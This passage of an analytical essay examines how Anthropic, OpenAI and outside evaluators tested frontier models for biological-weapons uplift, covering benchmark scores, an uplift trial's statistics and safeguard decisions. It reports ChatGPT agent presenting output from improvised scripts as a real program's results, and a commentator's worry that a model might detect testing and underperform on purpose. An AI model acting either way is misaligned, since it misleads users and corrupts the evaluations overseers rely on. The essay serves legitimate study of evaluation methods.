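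The scores behind the table don't help much either. o3 scored higher than gpt-5-thinking on the tacit knowledge set and had the higher average on three of the four tests in SecureBio's comparison. ChatGPT agent led on ProtocolQA, but it had browsing and still scored below the median scientist. gpt-5-thinking's only clear lead on OpenAI's own troubleshooting tests was a single point on TroubleshootingBench.

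Both companies had other evidence, so their decisions weren't arbitrary, but nobody could have predicted from the troubleshooting scores alone which models would get the safeguards. Models with ordinary safeguards were already beating the virology baseline well before May 2025, so by then it had failed as a way to rule out danger.

### Objections to the tests

Every troubleshooting question describes a failure that someone has already noticed, using details that a specialist has chosen because they matter. In the virology test, the specialist has often supplied the right picture too. The student with the empty gel lane might not think to mention whether she ran a control. SecureBio partly agrees with a similar objection, that asking such a detailed question already takes a good deal of expertise. But it replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can take a beginner to the point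 where people get stuck, and that the test covers the problems on which virologists expect a person without experienced guidance to fail.

That answers the worry that beginners would never get far enough to need expert advice, but it is less convincing about beginners who get that far and then overlook the decisive detail. A human adviser would ask questions to find it. These tests are easier than that because the model gets a complete and relevant description, but also harder because it can't ask for more information or correct itself after a failed attempt. For both reasons, a score from one exchange is poor evidence about sustained guidance.

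These tests involve no hands-on laboratory work. Epoch AI accepts that multiple-choice questions, including OpenAI's "tacit knowledge" questions, generally miss the bodily kind of tacit knowledge, and that text-based trials miss it too. It adds that the tests hardly cover access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. But it thinks sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, since virologists discussing these risks do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. Anyone who regards the other kinds of tacit knowledge as a barrier should be more worried when models do well on questions about them.

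Epoch AI doubts that the errors inserted into ProtocolQA's published protocols resemble the ones people make, and notes that an attacker could look up the correct version. TroubleshootingBench largely avoids the second problem because its protocols are unpublished. Its errors are also invented, but by people who have used the procedure and know how it tends to go wrong. Of the public benchmarks that developers reported most often, Epoch AI considered the virology test by far the most informative about real risk, because it tests practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens.

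Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI charted models' scores on biology benchmarks, taking many of its figures from Lennart Justen's 2025 comparison of models. In early 2023, models scored below the expert baseline on most of the benchmarks in the chart, and two years later they scored clearly above it. By June 2025, all of the three most common benchmarks except the virology test were largely saturated. One of the saturated sets included the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, but OpenAI's models still scored below scientists on the open-ended version of the same kind of question. Saturation can therefore be due as much to having answer options to choose from as to mastery of the subject.

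Epoch AI considers a high benchmark score ambiguous, much as Anthropic does a high score on its rule-out tests, because benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications. It concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made the danger plausible and hard to dismiss. It therefore judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. Its main complaint was that companies withheld details of no obvious use to an attacker, such as the range of possible scores on a test, so outsiders had little choice but to trust the companies' conclusions.

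That June, Zach Stein-Perlman made a related criticism from the other direction. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected that developers published strong results on biological threats without explaining why those results indicated safety. His objection applies most strongly to models without heightened safeguards, such as o3. If a model beats nearly all virologists at troubleshooting and its developer still places it below the danger threshold, the developer has to base its case for safety on something other than the troubleshooting score. Epoch AI's point about high scores leaves room for such a case, but the developer still has to make it.

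Better questions could delay saturation, but the answer keys are also becoming a problem, because a model that answers correctly loses marks when the key is wrong. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it has begun to ask how to measure progress in areas where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

### Scores in late 2026

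Models have kept improving on the virology test. SecureBio measured 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any of the human experts who took the test. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put that model at about 54 per cent, and again above every expert on all the knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, gives the latest score as about 61 per cent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar score, and the two rank highest among the models charted. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 per cent on a revised version that SecureBio built to resist shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably explain little of its score on the original.

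GPT-6.2 Astra's other results were mixed. It did slightly better than earlier models on the pathogen test but worse on the molecular biology and World Class Biology tests. SecureBio saw continued strong performance but no distinct increase in biological ability.

OpenAI published a full set of scores on its four troubleshooting tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026:

| Test | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as right answers |
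|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because newer models decline more of the questions. GPT-6 Astra's tacit knowledge scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that it refused or only partly answered for safety reasons. It falls well short of the threshold if those 16 count as wrong, but passes easily if they count as right, which is how OpenAI counts them to get a conservative upper bound.

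SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scoring, and by that method the tacit knowledge score would be about 86 per cent, also a pass. But when a model refuses many questions, the ones it answers may not be typical. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90 per cent of SecureBio's pathogen test, so its high score there is based on the small share of questions it answered.

OpenAI counted all four tests except ProtocolQA as passed. It believes that the tacit knowledge set may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, and is considering retiring both. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a life-sciences model, has a section on each test except the tacit knowledge set. More than a year after GPT-5, a much stronger model still scored below OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA, and reached the median scientist's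 42 per cent only if its refusals counted as right answers. OpenAI has not published an explanation of why the test with the most glaring errors is the hardest for models.

Scores on OpenAI's tests at the High level fell slightly with GPT-6.2, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his review of the system card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and deliberately underperform, though this tendency in general concerned him more than these particular scores. SecureBio measured a three-point gain for the same model on the virology test, which suggests that the model had not become less capable overall.

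Developers have begun to try tests that go beyond questions and answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a wet lab workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. In simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its initial findings.

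## Anthropic's ASL-3 activation and the risk it could not rule out

Anthropic explains why Claude Opus 4 received heightened safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 did not in section 7.2 of the Claude 4 system card, which describes its biological tests. Troubleshooting scores do not account for the difference. Anthropic's internal Frontier Red Team tested both models at several points in their training and wrote a report, which a second internal group reviewed and criticised. The report included scores from every version of each model, so a worrying result from an early version still counted. The decision then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

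### The planning trial

The trial closest to Anthropic's threshold tested whether Claude helps people write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited outside participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor and put them in groups of eight to ten. Each person had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Nobody received advice on how to use the tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

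| Group | Average score | Uplift (score divided by control score) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

An earlier round with Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic compared these figures with two thresholds from its threat analysis. Uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

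Every plan the novices wrote in the trial had critical failures, including those written with Claude Opus 4. In its September 2025 post on language models and biological risk, Anthropic reported that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's.

### How precise the uplift figure is

One person can noticeably shift an average over eight to ten people. If the internet-only group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, Claude Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.8, exactly at the threshold. In a group of nine, one person scoring 22.5 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

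Anthropic does not define the ± figures, so the uncertainty in the ratio depends on what they mean. Suppose first that they are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the averages. Thirteen points is 52 per cent of the control group's 25 but only 21 per cent of the Opus group's 63, so most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, which did not use Claude. For independent groups, relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, or 56 per cent here. If this is treated as an error in the logarithm of the ratio, a standard approximation, dividing and multiplying 2.53 by about 1.75 gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.4 to 4.4.

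The ± figures might instead be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores varied. The averages would then be more precise, because averaging over nine people cuts the error to a third. If the figures are standard errors, the averages would be much less precise.

| Assumed meaning of the ± figures | Approximate 95% interval, Claude Opus 4 | Approximate 95% interval, Claude Sonnet 4 |
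|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for each average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of each average | About 1 upwards, with no upper limit | About 0.6 upwards, with no upper limit |

The last row has no upper limit because the control group's true average could then be close to zero. Fieller's method, a more exact way to calculate an interval for a ratio, raises the upper limits for Claude Opus 4 in the first two rows to 3.9 and 5.4.

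The interval for Claude Opus 4 includes 2.8 under every assumption, so the trial could not establish whether the model's true uplift was above or below that threshold. Even with the narrowest interval, someone with no prior view would give roughly a 30 per cent chance that it was above 2.8. Anthropic's refusal to treat 2.53 as a pass was therefore reasonable. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is also less reassuring than it looks, because its interval in the second row extends above 2.8.

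The upper line, a ratio of 5 between the assisted and control groups' scores, cannot be reached if the top mark is 100 per cent. With the control group at 25 per cent, the assisted group would need 125 per cent, as Epoch AI pointed out, though it allowed that the scale might go above 100. Anthropic also gave the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula. Epoch AI guessed that this means the gain divided by the assisted score, which for Claude Opus 4 is 38 divided by 63, or 0.60. That measure reaches 0.8 when the ratio reaches 5, so it has the same problem. If raw uplift is instead the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would need 105 per cent.

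With that control group, the trial could find a model acceptable or leave its status unclear, but it could never find significant additional risk. This is probably because Anthropic worked out its thresholds for real attempts, in which very few unaided people would succeed and a fivefold increase is easy to imagine. It then applied a similar threshold to written plans, which it considered a much weaker proxy for real attempts, and called this conservative. The lower threshold is conservative, since an improvement in a plan probably leads to a smaller improvement in practice, but the upper threshold became impossible to reach.

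The highest possible uplift ratio also falls as the comparison group's scores improve. If people with only the internet had averaged 36 per cent, even perfect plans from the Claude group would have given an uplift below 2.8, so any model would have counted as acceptable.

### Red-teaming, virology tasks and knowledge questions

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also carried out expert red-teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries to find out how much help a model gives. They spent three days in long conversations with standard and helpful-only versions of the models. Anthropic asked for a detailed report on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk, and set no pass mark. For Claude Opus 4, the testers noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. For Claude Sonnet 4, they found some improvement,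 but too little to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Several outside partners told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. They had seen many models, and a three-day conversation can reveal things that a question set misses, but outsiders cannot check their impression. The same red-teaming also found that the model still did poorly in other key parts of the process.

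In the long virology tasks, the model itself had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeded only if it got every subtask right. Anthropic developed two of these tasks, each about a different biological agent, with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set for ruling a model in, and 0.72 on the second, in the range that calls for further evaluation. Anthropic reported that the results increased its concern, but did not treat the 0.83 as proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

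There are good reasons for that restraint, since both scores are based on five attempts by the model. The first, labelled "max of 5", is the best result of the five. The second, labelled "pass@5", conventionally means the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in five would mean about 22 per cent for each. Using the best of five makes sense for a developer measuring the most a model can do, but a novice would have to recognise which of the five answers was right.

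The improvement was also uneven. Anthropic attributed the gains over Claude Sonnet 3.7 mainly to the part of the tasks that involved designing genetic sequences, not to the laboratory protocols. Design is done on a computer, and a better design does not help someone whose experiment keeps failing. The tasks gave much stronger evidence that Claude Opus 4 had improved at design than that it had improved at giving laboratory advice.

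By contrast, the results on the knowledge questions gave no reason for an upgrade. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts marked the answers by hand. A model would have met Anthropic's threshold if it matched or beat human experts on more than 80 per cent of the questions, or at least 27. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than the experts on 17, and two older models had managed 18. Anthropic considered the marking unreliable, but even a generous allowance for error would not change the conclusion.

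Deloitte contributed to all four kinds of evidence. It marked the trial, did the red-teaming, helped develop the virology tasks and wrote the knowledge questions. The results are therefore less independent than the number of tests suggests, because a mistaken view at Deloitte about what matters in a weapons project could have affected all of them. However, the results on the knowledge questions show that Deloitte's involvement did not push every result in the same direction.

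### From close results to ASL-3

Anthropic's argument for applying ASL-3 can be set out in four steps:

1. Anthropic must apply ASL-3 to a model unless it has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold.
2. To count as sufficiently far below, a model has to fall clearly short on the tests that stand in for the threshold.
3. Claude Opus 4 did not fall clearly short.
4. Anthropic therefore had to apply ASL-3.

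The first step is a rule, which Anthropic restated when it announced the upgrade. No test result could refute the rule, though someone could object that it is too cautious.

The word "sufficiently" in the second step calls for a margin, but Anthropic did not publish how wide that margin should be. The step also assumes that the tests track the threshold, which concerns real help towards a real weapon. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not publish.

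The evidence for the third step is good, although some of it conflicts. The planning trial could not distinguish 2.53 from 2.8, the model scored above the upper threshold on one virology task and in the middle range on the other, and the red-teamers reported more risk. Only the results on the knowledge questions suggested that the model was far from dangerous. Rejecting the third step would mean giving those results more weight than all the other evidence, even though Anthropic itself thought the scoring of those questions had low reliability.

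The conclusion follows, but it may not fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model. Its announcement gives two justifications. The policy requires ASL-3 when a model is not clearly below the threshold, and it also allows Anthropic to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. Either would have been enough, so better test results might have removed the requirement without changing the decision.

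### How much of the evidence was about troubleshooting

Very little of it was. The table sorts the main tests by the kind of help they measured.

| Test | Kind of help | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Writing a plan | 2.53 | 1.70 | 2.8 (acceptable), 5 (significant risk) |
| Deloitte's red-teaming | Advice in conversation | Substantially more risk in some parts | Some improvement | None |
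| Virology task 1 | Design and written protocols | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 (rule out), 0.80 (rule in) |
| Virology task 2 | Design and written protocols | 0.72 | 0.635 | 0.50 (rule out), 0.80 (rule in) |
| Knowledge questions | Supplying facts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting | Above expert average | Above expert average | 22.1% |

The Virology Capabilities Test was the only test devoted to troubleshooting. Anthropic set it aside as saturated because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, and Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than that model. Anthropic also used multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, which come close to troubleshooting, but did not mention them when it explained the upgrade. Deloitte's testers were looking for bottlenecks, so their conversations may have included diagnosing failures, but the published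 summary does not separate that from other advice.

The case for ASL-3 would have been just as strong without the troubleshooting test, which is odd because Anthropic was worried about sustained guidance through long projects that keep going wrong. The planning trial measured only how well a project might begin. It lasted two days and nobody carried out a plan, so nothing could fail and send a participant back to Claude for advice.

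A partial defence is that planning draws on some of the same knowledge as troubleshooting, since a good plan has to anticipate failures. Anthropic also acknowledged the gap and had begun to fund longer studies of laboratory skill. But in May 2025 it based its view that Claude might be dangerous as a patient troubleshooter much more on expert opinion about how weapons projects unfold than on measurements of Claude Opus 4.

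### Why Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3. Its uplift in the planning trial was only slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7's, and Deloitte found the two models similar and both clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4. Anthropic went further in its report on activating ASL-3, writing that Claude Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern.

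Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.50 and 0.80 on both virology tasks, the same range as Claude Opus 4's second result. Anthropic could rule a model out only if it scored below 0.50, yet it justified leaving Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 partly by noting that the model was below 0.80, the rule-in threshold. A score below 0.80 means that a model has not been shown to be dangerous, but Anthropic's policy calls for evidence that it is safe. The planning trial also used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more analysis but did not expect it to change the outcome.

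The decision is easier to defend on the evidence as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude Opus 4 on every informative test except the knowledge questions, where they tied, and experts who had talked to both models saw a clear difference. A developer can reasonably combine several imperfect results into one judgement, but if it does so for the weaker model, the pass marks for individual tests matter less than their precision suggests.

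Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, under ASL-2, although it scored 0.76 on the first virology task, closer to Claude Opus 4's 0.83 than to Claude Sonnet 4's 0.55. By then Anthropic had simplified its rule, requiring ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities, as measured by automated tests, were similar to or greater than those of Claude Opus 4. It reserved the expensive planning trials for models below the frontier whose status needed closer examination.

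The rule is practical, since a company that releases several models a year cannot easily recruit new groups of novices to test each one. But it also made Claude Opus 4 the standard for judging other models, although Anthropic had never established whether Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold. Scores on these tests also don't track general capability perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 on the first virology task, higher than the later and generally more capable Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic argues that models at ASL-2 could give an attacker only limited help, even with full access. The model's score of 0.76 on one task doesn't refute that, but it leaves a narrow margin.

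### Kaplan's explanation and the outside response

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" where it could not rule out a risk. His concern was that the model might help a novice like Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, make a far more destructive weapon. He argued that most other terrorist attacks might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions. On that view, a modest probability is enough to justify protection, without proof that the model would succeed.

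Kaplan also told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". This was more alarming than the system card. The card's results did leave that possibility open, but the TIME article did not mention that every participant in the planning trial hit critical failures. Kaplan said Claude Opus 4 performed significantly better in the trials than Google search and earlier models, which fits the published averages.

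TIME's reservation was that Anthropic's policy is voluntary and the company itself decides whether it has complied. Epoch AI made the related point that a developer might test or report too little, because finding a danger brings extra work and restrictions. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision went against that incentive. The decisions to leave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 are better places to look for the problem, since there the company was deciding that its own models did not need the stricter safeguards.

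Epoch AI is right to object to the impossible upper threshold, but this barely weakens Anthropic's decision, which depended only on the lower one. Its objection to the secrecy of Deloitte's rubric matters more. Without the rubric, outsiders cannot tell whether a score of 63 per cent means a plan that nearly works or one that covers many easy steps and misses the hard ones. Anthropic could reply that a detailed rubric would itself show what a weapons plan needs, and Epoch AI accepted that part of the secrecy is probably justified.

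Epoch AI also thought Anthropic was wrong to call the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, because scores still had room to rise. Anthropic later used the test to show the trend, reporting 48.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Critics could make these points largely because Anthropic had published so much. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear pass marks for individual tests. Only Anthropic reported running text-based uplift trials on its current models, so nobody could tell how a rival model of similar ability, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, would have done in the planning trial.

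### Later determinations

When Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 system card in September 2025, it kept the statement that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold. In a post on biological risk that month, Anthropic described the planning trial as showing that AI could plausibly give a non-expert attacker better help than the internet. That is a weaker claim than the threshold requires, which is significant help towards an actual weapon.

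The February 2026 risk report added no new trial. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reused the planning and red-teaming results from Claude Opus 4, and it remained unsure how dangerous either model was. The report lists 2.8, which had marked the limit of acceptable risk in 2025, as "the ASL-3 threshold" for the planning trial and does not mention the upper line of 5. But for the virology tasks, the same table lists the old rule-in line of 0.80 as the threshold. Anthropic judged the remaining risk from all its models, with their safeguards in place, to be "very low but not negligible".

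In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that ASL-3 was right for that model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and not on track to give reliable answers for Claude Opus 5. His concern is understandable, because stronger models were passing the tests while the evidence from human participants still came from a model released the previous May.

Anthropic's rewritten policy then replaced CBRN-3 with two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under the new policy. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, describes less emphasis on ruling models in or out and more on overall risk. It lists the CB-1 threshold as "likely crossed".

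| Model | Anthropic's position on help with known weapons |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Could not rule it out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | ASL-3, with significant uncertainty about the real risk |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | CB-1 likely crossed, according to the summary |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
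| Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |

In 2025 Anthropic "treated" a model as dangerous without having found that it was. It used the same wording for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic now applies the label beyond its largest models too, and its Transparency Hub lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as treated in the same way.

Anthropic's later determinations about newer models are consistent with its 2025 forecast that models would soon be near or over the threshold, although in the summary for Claude Mythos Preview the threshold is only "likely crossed". They do not settle whether Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model, had already crossed it or would have failed a better test. Anthropic had little practical reason to find out once every leading model was getting the safeguards.

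By the autumn of 2026, the dispute had moved to novel weapons. The system card reproduced in *Claude Fable 5* calls the finding that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic again ruled out CB-2 for Claude Opus 5.5, citing weaknesses that limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2. It objected, however, that the finding depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no one outside had checked the biological and chemical evidence. The review mentions the lower threshold, which Anthropic could not rule out in 2025, only in a footnote saying that Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached it.

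## OpenAI's High designations and the argument from accumulated gains

Anthropic's policy left it little choice but to apply heightened safeguards when it could not show that Claude Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. OpenAI's framework left the decision to the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group and leadership, so OpenAI's reasons matter more, and it gave two different ones within three weeks. In July 2025, it justified ChatGPT agent's High designation by arguing that a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous one. In August, it designated gpt-5-thinking High mainly so that its own organisation would be ready for later versions.

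### Six months on the cusp

OpenAI had been describing its models as nearly High since February 2025. That month it published a system card for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that carries out long web searches and ran on an early version of o3. On the four-level scale then in force, the Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological weapons, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But OpenAI added that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats, which would qualify them as High. It expected models to reach that level soon.

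In April OpenAI released o3 itself under the rewritten framework. The system card repeats the February passage about the cusp. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini reached High, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, its formal case that a High model's protections are good enough. It had still put in place what it called significant mitigations.

The April evidence looked slightly more worrying at the time than it does now. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in published protocols, a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43 per cent, one point above the median scientist. By July, OpenAI had done more to stop models from looking up the answers, and the score had fallen below the median.

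On 18 June, OpenAI moved from describing its current models to forecasting that upcoming ones would reach High. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He was more worried about people reproducing threats that experts already know well than about new ones. OpenAI conceded that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. It wanted to act anyway because it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. The forecast is weak evidence of danger because OpenAI itself decided, a month later, whether it had come true.

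To explain why it treated ChatGPT agent as High, OpenAI pointed to an incremental improvement over models that were already on the cusp of the High threshold. It accepted that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but wrote that, "collectively, we believe that steps like these can move the model across" the threshold. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

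| Model (2025) | OpenAI's stated position | Biology results compared with o3 | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (February) | On the cusp | An early o3 tuned for browsing | Medium, under the old framework |
| o3 (April) | On the cusp | – | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Small gains may add up | Similar, but better where searching helps | High |
| gpt-oss-120b, worst case (August) | Did not reach High | Mostly a little lower on OpenAI's tests, similar on SecureBio's | Below High |
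| gpt-5-thinking (August) | Still on the cusp | Similar | High |

OpenAI used the same phrase in February, April and August. If small gains had been moving its models steadily towards the threshold, the description should have changed. The "cusp" seems to have been a broad range of uncertainty, much like the uncertainty that remained about Claude Opus 4 after Anthropic's tests, and successive OpenAI models could stay within it.

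### What testers found in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's own question sets showed little difference between ChatGPT agent and o3, so the case that the new model was better relied heavily on the judgment of people who had used it. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tried a helpful-only version and judged it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that involve finding and analysing several sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

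To test whether the agent could answer questions that o3 usually got wrong, they took 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 got right at most three times in ten, along with 10 easier ones as controls. The agent answered the controls correctly and failed on the hard questions, as o3 had. They also took ten questions each from the pathogen and molecular biology tests, but those comparisons went wrong because the agent stopped searching and running code during the testing. It instead answered after a single burst of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long, and scored below o3.

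The clearest gain came on World Class Biology. SecureBio chose ten questions that require thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3 had a 15 per cent chance on each question, it would get four or more right by luck in about one run in twenty, so the improvement is probably real. But because the chosen questions favour a model that is good at searching, the result does not show how much better the agent would have done on the whole test.

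The agent designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly in nearly every run. But when it could not install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's, as o3 had done. A specialist might notice the substitution, but a beginner could easily use an invented result in an experiment.

Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of hands-on work on highly dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours red-teaming the agent to test how readily it answered high-risk questions and how much hazardous knowledge it had. Its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to find. It could also combine several tasks, so a single request might produce background reading, an experimental design, protocols and practical advice. That would help someone begin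 a project, but it is less clear that it would help them work out why an experiment later failed.

The seven outside experts' tests addressed more directly who would benefit. Each expert spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the agent, trying tasks that included retrieving protocols and troubleshooting, and then filled in a survey. They rated the agent at about the level of a subject-matter expert on tasks it could answer in conversation. It did worse when it had to carry out a task itself, and sometimes gave incomplete responses or ran into technical faults. The experts scored its success across all tasks at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

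The experts expected the agent would most help graduate students and researchers moving in from other disciplines, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. They thought it might reduce days of research to minutes for these people.

This fits the High threshold poorly, because High concerns novices and the experts saw the most benefit for people with more experience. The experts warned that the agent's errors could set semi-experienced users back by months. Such errors would presumably delay a novice at least as long, in a project for which OpenAI assumed weeks or months of use. The experts answered that a resourceful novice might persist regardless. They may be right, but this was an estimate, and none of the evaluations in the system card tested what beginners could do with the agent.

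There was little evidence that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at troubleshooting. It did no better than earlier models on virology, and although it led on ProtocolQA, it still scored below the median scientist. Most of the improvement was in finding and combining sources.

### When small steps add up

OpenAI is right that comparing each model only with the one before can miss gains that accumulate. Suppose a developer's tests cannot reliably detect a difference of less than three points, and five releases in a row each gain two points. No single comparison will reliably detect a gain, but the fifth model will be ten points better than the model that preceded the first.

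Developers can solve this problem by comparing each new model with a fixed reference point, such as the threshold itself or an earlier model they have fully assessed. Anthropic's policy takes the second approach by measuring progress from the last model the company assessed.

Even with a fixed reference, the argument works only if the gains are in abilities relevant to the threshold and the starting point is close enough for them to make a difference. ChatGPT agent's gain in searching probably meets the first condition to some extent, because a novice would need help finding obscure information. The second condition depends on OpenAI's judgement that earlier models were on the cusp, and OpenAI never gave a figure for how close they were. The argument shows that some release will eventually cross the threshold if the gains continue, but not which one.

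Later scores support the general worry better than the evidence from July 2025 did. SecureBio's virology scores for OpenAI's models rose by nine points between April and November 2026, in steps of two to four points. One of those steps brought the score to 57.8 per cent, which OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The total gain since o3 is 17 to 19 points, depending on which of o3's published scores is used.

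The timing of the first High designation is harder to explain. Let *p* be the chance that a model meets the High threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Treating the model as High is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *H*/*C* is greater than 1/*p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* was 30 per cent for o3 and 35 per cent for ChatGPT agent. Safeguards would then have been worthwhile if the harm was more than 3.3 times their cost for o3, or 2.9 times for ChatGPT agent. Only someone who estimated the ratio at between 2.9 and 3.3 would have wanted safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July but not for o3 in April. OpenAI was worried about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, so it is hard to see why its estimate would fall in such a narrow range.

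However, designating a model High had probably become much less disruptive by July. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a High model until its safeguards are sufficient, so a High finding in April might have delayed o3. In June, OpenAI reported that it had rolled out early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models and had used the experience to improve both its technical systems and its human review. OpenAI did not give the reduced disruption as a reason for the ChatGPT agent decision, but it explains the timing better than the size of the model's improvement does.

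### gpt-oss and the position of the line

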